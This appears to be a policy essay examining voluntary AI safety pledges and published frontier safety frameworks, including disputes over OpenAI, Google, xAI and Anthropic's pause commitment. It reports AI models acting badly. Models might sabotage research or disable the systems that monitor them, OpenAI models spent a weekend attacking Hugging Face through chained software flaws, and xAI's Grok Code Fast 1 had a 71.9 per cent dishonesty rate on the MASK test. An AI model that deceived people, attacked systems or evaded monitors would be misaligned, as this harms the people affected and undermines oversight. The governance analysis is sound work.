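In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, LaCasse reports. King Charles III had invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. Under the ten principles, developers will make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep it under human control. Other principles concern prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Microsoft had stayed out of the White House accord. It may have had its own reasons for signing this one, but general principles are easier to accept than a promise to hire an auditor.

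The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that pledges like these can weaken one another. He writes mainly about governments, which promised to cooperate on AI safety at Bletchley in 2023 and made similar declarations at summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. He compares such declarations to money that a central bank prints too freely. The first declaration may focus attention and the second may reinforce it, but by the tenth or twentieth, people have learned that nothing follows from them. People may also feel protected and stop pressing for real rules, which is close to what Hathaway feared about human rights treaties.

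Floridi argues that unenforced pledges do damage when they replace law, but that some prepare the way for it, as decades of voluntary data protection principles did in Europe. He suggests looking for four features: a review or expiry clause, a timetable leading to a binding rule, duties for particular actors, and some form of monitoring or reporting. A text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for law.

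The White House accord does better on this test than its critics might expect, because it gives each signatory specific tasks and requires reports, though only to the company's own board. The December timetable added a first review of compliance. Neither the accord nor the 2023 commitments included a timetable leading to a law, though signatories were to keep the 2023 commitments only until regulation took over. The Dumfries House Principles look weaker than either, because most of them are general statements about how to build AI.

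If pledges steadily lost their force, later ones should require less or fewer companies should comply with them. It is unclear whether the 2026 accord requires less, because it dropped public reporting but added external auditors and board committees. Compliance can't be judged until the new deadlines have passed. It is clearer that the number of pledges can grow without any more testing. Anthropic publishes a list of its promises and what it has done about each, which Wang and colleagues praise as a model for other companies. But promises to the White House, to the G7 group of rich democracies and at the 2024 Seoul summit overlap so much that one round of red-teaming can count towards all three.

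Floridi says that his argument would fail if repeated declarations turned out to have made binding agreements more likely. California and the European Union have since put into law some of what developers had volunteered to do, which is some evidence against his argument, although lawmakers might have acted without the pledges. Federal policy fits his account better, since Trump offered the accord while opposing federal legislation. But his opposition and the deadlock in Congress both predated the accord, so it probably didn't prevent a law from passing. The accord would do more harm if a later Congress were ready to legislate and the companies could cite their auditors as a reason to wait.

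## The spread of published safety frameworks after Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies each pledged to publish a safety framework, a policy describing which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what safeguards follow if it finds them. Outsiders can check this commitment more easily than they can check red-teaming. Three leading developers already had a framework. By March 2025 there were twelve, counting an unfinished draft, and no other safety norm has spread so visibly among AI developers.

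### From one framework to twelve

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of published safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces what followed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* is dated 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, according to the list of versions on its *Frontier Safety* page. Four days later, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia had agreed to publish safety frameworks.

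The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) asked each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Outsiders should be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the text named nobody to judge whether the company had respected them. A company could also change its approach, as long as it published its reasons.

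The deadline for publishing a framework was the next summit, which opened in Paris in February 2025. Ten of the original sixteen signatories eventually published one. Four more companies signed after Seoul. Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax did not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute as signatories without a framework. IBM summarised the governance it already had, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

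Elon Musk's xAI was the most conspicuous latecomer. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it met the deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders and finished the document in August 2025, six months late. Some frameworks published on time were also incomplete. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, had not met every part of the promise.

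### Cascade, imitation or preparation for law

Some of this looks like the norm cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink described. Only three of the twenty companies that eventually signed had a framework before Seoul, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink thought a cascade usually requires. But those three were building the most capable models, so nobody could dismiss the practice as something only minor companies did. Nine others followed within about ten months. xAI's placeholders suggest that the pledge had some effect, because a company planning a framework for its own reasons would be unlikely to publish an empty one just as a deadline arrived.

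But a cascade should strengthen as fewer companies hold out, and this one stopped. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, including xAI's draft, and the same twelve in December. By then, six signatories had been in breach of an explicit promise for ten months without any visible penalty. The adopters seem to have responded more to governments' request, which set a deadline, than to one another.

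Companies copied one another's methods. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, says in a footnote that two of its required reports parallel Anthropic's, and in another credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for which risks to track. Copying good procedures is sensible and can help a norm spread, but companies copied the undemanding parts most faithfully. In METR's comparison, all twelve policies describe some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy, but only nine set capability thresholds, which the Seoul text had required of everyone. Nine include conditions for halting a deployment and eight include conditions for halting development, while Cohere's includes neither.

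*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks and calculated that one combining every leading practice would earn 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. Each of those practices was already in use at some company, so technical difficulty can't explain most of the gap, and the typical company chose to promise less than its peers had shown was possible.

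Anticipation of new laws explains the later versions better than the first ones. No law required a framework when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote their first ones. By late 2025, California was about to require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union had asked for something similar. xAI's replacement, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is dated 31 December, just before the Californian law took effect. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that analyses "systemic risk", the term European law uses, and Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance document.

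The three explanations therefore fit different years. The first companies acted without a deadline or a legal duty, most of the others joined when governments asked them to, and approaching laws prompted some of the rewriting. None of this required coercion before late 2025, which counts against the claim that norms only follow power. But publishing a document is easy for a large company, so a better test is what companies did when their own framework would have delayed or blocked a release.

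### OpenAI and a disputed condition

The Midas Project has documented three releases that, in its view, broke or evaded the developer's own framework. The main account of them, Gallagher's, comes from the group making the accusations, but the companies' documents confirm much of it.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, its requirements include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale use inside OpenAI. Unlike safeguards against misuse, which protect against malicious users, these protect against the model itself, which might sabotage research or disable the systems that monitor it.

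On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety report, describes how the company monitored its own staff's use of the model. The monitoring ran after the fact, so it could not stop harm in progress, and OpenAI concedes in the card that it would not have been adequate for the formal report on safeguards that the framework describes. In a note, OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber capability came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

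The condition "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" was already in the original table, but in the column that describes the danger, not the one that lists the required safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Calvin's reading is better, though the text gives some support to OpenAI's.

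Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card reports that US government testers saw the new model still producing novel results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. This makes the exemption look less safe, though it doesn't show that the model could run a whole attack unaided.

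The framework did influence this release in another way. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was highly capable in cybersecurity, but rated it High as a precaution because it had passed all three of the company's tests. Because of that rating, the company set up automatic monitoring to block dangerous requests, made frequent users of risky functions verify their identity, and had outside testers spend about 3,500 hours attacking part of the system. A company that didn't take its framework seriously could have given the model a lower rating and avoided both the work and the argument. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to keep criminals off its service, so the framework doesn't fully explain the safeguards against misuse, while the company had fewer reasons beyond the framework to install the safeguards it left out.

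OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. California's attorney general could have treated a breach of the framework as a breach of state law. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

A similar dispute arose in July 2026 over a more serious rule. OpenAI models had spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by chaining together previously unknown software flaws. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that this met the plain meaning of Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked about this (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean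 the company has*, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing another version of the framework.

### Google and an unannounced model

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model uses more computation on each question. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) explains how the company measured capabilities such as reasoning and academic knowledge. For a risk assessment, Google pointed to the one for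 Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025.

A Google spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done "additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that users had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

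This is the weakest of the three accusations. Part of the jump in the score must come from the extra computation, since the comparison is between Deep Think and an ordinary model. The inference about the newer model is plausible but unproven. If Google did run additional evaluations, it may have followed its framework, because a promise to evaluate is not necessarily a promise to publish the results. The first reply was still poor, since the framework's test is whether performance has materially increased, and saying that the underlying model is the same doesn't answer that. Only Google knows what it tested and when, and no outside body was responsible for finding out.

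### xAI and a number

xAI's rule was much more precise. Its August 2025 framework used MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then counts how often it contradicts those beliefs. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives its dishonesty rate on MASK as 71.9 per cent.

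xAI argues in the card that this result posed no serious concern because the model was meant for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Yet xAI also says there that it ran the honesty test because people can use the model for general-purpose chat. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a bigger danger with coding agents, which act on computer systems, than with chatbots. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company never directly acknowledged breaking its rule. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

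xAI had left itself some room. Its framework introduced the thresholds as ones that the company "may utilize", which is a strange verb for a limit. No regulator could have settled the matter in August 2025, because California's law was not yet in force.

xAI neither followed its precise rule nor openly rejected it, as the governments that left the mine ban had done. It kept the number and narrowed the set of models to which the number applied. Precision still made a difference, because anyone who could compare 71.9 with 50 could see the problem, whereas the dispute over Google turns on facts that only Google has. But precision alone did not stop the release.

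### A report card from an advocacy group

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, tries to supply some of the missing pressure by grading developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a deliberate attempt at social sanction through "reputational pressure". For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. They used evidence available by 3 June, including a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weight the evidence, and the institute averaged the results.

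The grades follow the American scale, on which a C is worth 2.0 and an A 4.0. Z.ai is the current name of Zhipu.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ (1.32) |
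| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F (0.33) |

Among the Chinese developers, signing made no visible difference to whether they published a framework. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul, has no framework, and neither do Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later and hadn't published one by December 2025. Chinese companies may still take precautions without publishing a framework. The reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Alibaba and Z.ai ranked above xAI. The index attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation and criticises Z.ai for deferring entirely to the government on the gravest risks. If that is right, the state keeps these companies careful,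 as the power claim would predict.

xAI's row shows how little a published framework can be worth. It earned a D for its framework, one step above the D− of two companies that had none. The institute found that nothing in xAI's procedures connected crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment, so the thresholds were "effectively non-binding".

The institute is not neutral, having long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had made accusations against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download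 and adapt, because their customers choose the safety controls. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much they disagreed. Small differences between companies' grades mean little, and a panel with other priorities might have given every company higher grades.

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. This is its most important finding, and it depends less on the panel's judgment because the frameworks are public and anyone can compare the versions. Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a competitor clause that ties the strength of its safeguards partly to a rival's. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) at the time that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

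OpenAI's clause places real limits on when the company can lower its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The announcement would expose any use of the clause to criticism. But OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions, and the Seoul text contains no exception for what rivals do.

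The four companies publicly changed their strict wording rather than keeping it and quietly ignoring it, much as Finland openly left the mine ban treaty. Publication probably encouraged this, because a company that has published a rule can expect someone to check its next release against it. The Seoul commitments allow companies to revise their frameworks if they publish their reasons, so a company can weaken its framework substantially without breaking the commitments.

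There is little sign so far that bad grades change companies' conduct. Meta's overall grade rose from the previous edition, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was influencing discussions inside companies, and took their growing willingness to answer it as proof that they care. But he has an interest in believing this, and answering a survey is much easier for a company than delaying a model.

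### Publishing a framework and being bound by it

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions. Outsiders must be able to observe what a company does, a competent body must be able to make the company justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Published frameworks and safety reports partly meet the first condition. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI or xAI would have known there was anything to dispute. The second condition held only informally, since the companies could choose how fully to answer journalists and watchdogs. The third held only for OpenAI, where a state official could impose consequences, and it is unclear whether that official was looking into the dispute.

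So a company that publishes a framework can still decide what its words mean, as OpenAI did, choose which products it covers, as xAI did, or rewrite it before it becomes burdensome. These freedoms mattered little when most companies wrote their frameworks, because models were far below the thresholds. They mattered more as models approached the thresholds, and by mid-2026 four of the leading developers had rewritten their frameworks in this way. As the commitments became more burdensome, companies were much more likely to keep publishing frameworks than to retain the promise to stop.

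Gallagher proposes that companies no longer set their own standards. An independent board, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors check American businesses against. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to fix the best standards in law, and that technologists should lead. Ball's objection is serious, but it applies much less to interpreting rules than to writing them. An independent panel could have ruled on whether OpenAI's table required safeguards against misalignment, or whether xAI's limit had an exception for coding models, using only each company's own wording. The panel would not need the power to impose fines. If developers agreed in advance to publish its ruling before a release, staff and customers would know when a company went ahead against the ruling, and the company could no longer call the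 rule ambiguous.

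## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

The most demanding promise in any of the frameworks is to stop work on a model until it is safe enough. Anthropic made that promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. It had followed other parts of the same policy at some expense, so the case shows what a voluntary promise can achieve inside a company and where it fails.

### Thresholds, safety levels and the pause

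Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of conditional rules. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 required better protection against misuse and theft of model weights. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

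Anthropic promised to wait if a model was about to cross a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran safety work. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

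The promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and AI could help to prevent it. The second version of the policy, of October 2024, required only that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

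Anthropic could also amend the policy. That route required no reckless rival and no admission that its models were dangerous.

### What the policy changed

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The most important of these safeguards were classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. They also block some harmless requests, which annoys customers.

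The best evidence that the policy led to these safeguards comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured the company to resist jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the systems that run Claude and keep their costs down, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and companies offering Claude on their own platforms had to run the same checks. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, only some teams would have cared about this, and the protection would have been weak.

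The company also published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Governments' reports on torture seem to work similarly.

Karnofsky has an interest in Anthropic's reputation, but his account is more believable than ordinary praise because he credits the old policy with this success while arguing for replacing it, and he admits that he doesn't know whether the classifiers were worth the effort. The policy's effect is harder to judge because other developers introduced similar classifiers, perhaps in imitation. Anthropic describes the costs as reasonable, which suggests that it made a real but moderate sacrifice.

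The effect on security was less clear. The policy led Anthropic to limit how much data could leave its network, which makes it harder to copy a model's weights. But staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 required the company to prevent theft by skilled employees who already had access to the weights. On 14 May 2025, the month the safeguards took effect, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only those working for a state. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it. The Midas Project's *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark* (2025) criticised last-minute changes to the policy, thresholds it considered implausibly high, and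 wording too unclear to hold the company to.

Anthropic had changed smaller requirements in the same way. In a 2024 review, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of some other tests. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

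### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required a formal case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic added that ruling the threshold out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

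The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's advice to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely |
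| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past pandemics | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument to a standard that covers well-resourced attackers |
| Carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models won't do this |
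| Automate or dramatically speed up important research | Log critical AI development work and search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, test the models' alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers, nor insiders with full access, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

The old policy had presented some of this advice as Anthropic's own duty. Security good enough to keep state-backed thieves from stealing a model is now a recommendation, and Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause. It gave up promises about stronger safeguards it had yet to build but, as Williams and Freund note, did not lower any already in place.

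Two new types of document partly replace the old promises. Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are not "hard commitments", but that it will publicly grade itself on them. In a Risk Report every three to six months, the company must assess the danger from all its public models and some internal ones, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. The company must obtain an outside review if a report both covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

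Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy doesn't cover, and gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The July version, 3.4, lets the company restrict completely unredacted Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees, whereas most staff could previously read them. It also requires the company to disclose that it has made redactions. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December.

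The new documents have some substance. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages on whether the company's models might be misaligned, and includes Claude's own review of that assessment. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing it with the efforts of hundreds of outsiders to whom it had offered rewards. But Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, and it had chosen goals it thought it could reach.

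### Rivals, ambiguous tests and the pressure to find nothing

Anthropic's main reasons for the rewrite were that, if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

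The tests were also less decisive than the company had expected in 2023. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but this wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. This weakened the original plan, in which a model that crossed a threshold would give Anthropic clear evidence to take to governments and rivals.

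Anthropic had assumed that governments would help provide the hardest safeguards by the time they became necessary, but governments had done little. The company cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky also argues that when a threshold triggers a pause, everyone who assesses a model knows that an unwelcome answer could do the company enormous damage. This would be true even of a company with no rivals. Suppose the evidence makes it 40 per cent likely that a model has crossed the threshold. The company can readily declare that it has if the only consequence is a longer report. But if the consequence is stopping for a year, its leaders will want to be nearly certain, and ambiguous tests may never make them so. Karnofsky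 doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he says he felt the pressure.

The best argument for the change is that a promise to pause could make a company less willing to recognise danger, which could be worse than having no promise. But this is also an argument for having someone outside the company judge the danger, as nuclear companies do when they inspect one another's plants. Version 3.0 leaves the assessment to Anthropic's staff and removes most of its consequences.

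### The critics and GovAI

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic should not have paused merely because it had said it would, and credits it with announcing the change before it faced a pause. He objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people relied on the promise and Anthropic benefited from their trust. He cites an exchange in which a critic said it was unclear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger had also supported such policies in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast.

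Hubinger answered that he had said only that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. Karnofsky pointed out that METR had already suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, in its first post on such policies in 2023. Both points are accurate, but the complaint stands, because a company that can move the line whenever it likes has not told anyone when it will stop. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for this. Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that he and many other staff had presented the promise as firmer than it now appears, and that this showed poor judgment.

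The dispute also concerns what was supposed to enforce the promise. Karnofsky was frustrated that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow" and considered any loosening dishonourable. Mowshowitz replied that their anger was the enforcement mechanism. He is right that a promise without legal force needs someone to object when the company breaks it. But the objections came mostly from outside Anthropic. The staff members he quotes, such as Thomas and the researcher Sam Bowman, supported the new policy, although Thomas wrote of something like grief for the original. Employees who agree that a promise no longer makes sense won't hold their managers to it.

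Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and became more favourable as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they prefer. They value the Risk Reports, above all for covering internal models. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports, and they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. They also say that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had.

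The preference for honesty is sensible, but Anthropic had a fourth option, which was to keep the pause as its default and let an outside body decide when the escape clause applied. This would have reduced the company's temptation to understate the danger, though it would not have helped with competition from rivals.

### Changed before it was tested

Anthropic paid for the classifiers and kept them after the rewrite, and it never had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. The record therefore doesn't fit the view that the promise failed the first time it required a real sacrifice.

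The text of the promise was always conditional, but that does not explain what happened. The 2024 clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only if a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without equivalent protection. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It did not invoke the clause or make the public admission of danger that the clause required. Karnofsky considered waiting to use the clause but decided against it because he expected nobody to react.

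Anthropic therefore changed the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it, because its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the highest thresholds within two years. Karnofsky, who had pressed for the change for about a year, writes that he doesn't believe any frontier company would pause significantly on its own because of such a policy. Announcing the change early was more honest than breaking the promise later, and it gave outsiders time to adjust, but it doesn't protect them any better when a dangerous model is developed.

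Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told American securities regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already met the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress was 1.97 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, though most of the relevant researchers at both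 organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not met the threshold by July.

The old policy had a threshold much like this one, though Anthropic has since redefined it. People understood the old threshold to require security against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky thought Anthropic could achieve that in time only by pausing or doing something close to it. Under the new policy, reaching the threshold leads to more logging, testing and reporting. The rewrite removed the obligation to pause, less than nine months before Anthropic might have had to honour it.

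The announcement also gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of forecasts, without waiting for a model that clearly crossed it, and it is hard to imagine the company doing so if the declaration had meant a pause. But securities law may also explain some of the candour, because the statement appeared in a share prospectus, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face heavy legal penalties.

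Anthropic's handling of the pause supports the strong version of the power claim. Nobody could compel the company to stop, stopping would have been very expensive, and it rewrote the promise while recommending the same standard to everyone else. The classifiers count against the claim, because no authority required them in May 2025 and the policy probably made them stronger. The promise worked where keeping it was moderately expensive and didn't threaten Anthropic's position, but the company withdrew the part that might have done so.

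### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's competitor clause of April 2025 resembles Anthropic's clause of 2024, but its conditions are stricter. It applies only once a rival has developed or released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic's also applied when a rival was about to. It also doesn't let OpenAI lower its safeguards to the rival's level. Neither clause helps a company that reaches a threshold first, because there is no careless rival to cite.

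Under Version 3.0, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards that it will strengthen in certain circumstances, whereas it used to begin with strong ones that it might relax because of rivals. It promises to delay a model that could double the pace of AI progress if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and careless. OpenAI's clause is stronger as written, because it requires the company to justify weakening its safeguards.

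Anthropic's second case is half of a mutual promise, which might solve the problem of falling behind if other developers made the same one. But if two developers each promise to meet a high standard once the other has demonstrably met it, both can keep their word without ever meeting it, because each is waiting for the other. They need some way to start together, such as a fixed date on which both open their work to the same inspectors.

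A promise that depends on everyone is also fragile. If six companies are close to the frontier and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all six meet it is only about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 26 per cent. Karnofsky doubts that every company wants mutual restraint, since some developers not far behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the repeated game between two developers, a company that prefers the race to joint restraint loses nothing when the other retaliates. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

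### Pacing by agreement

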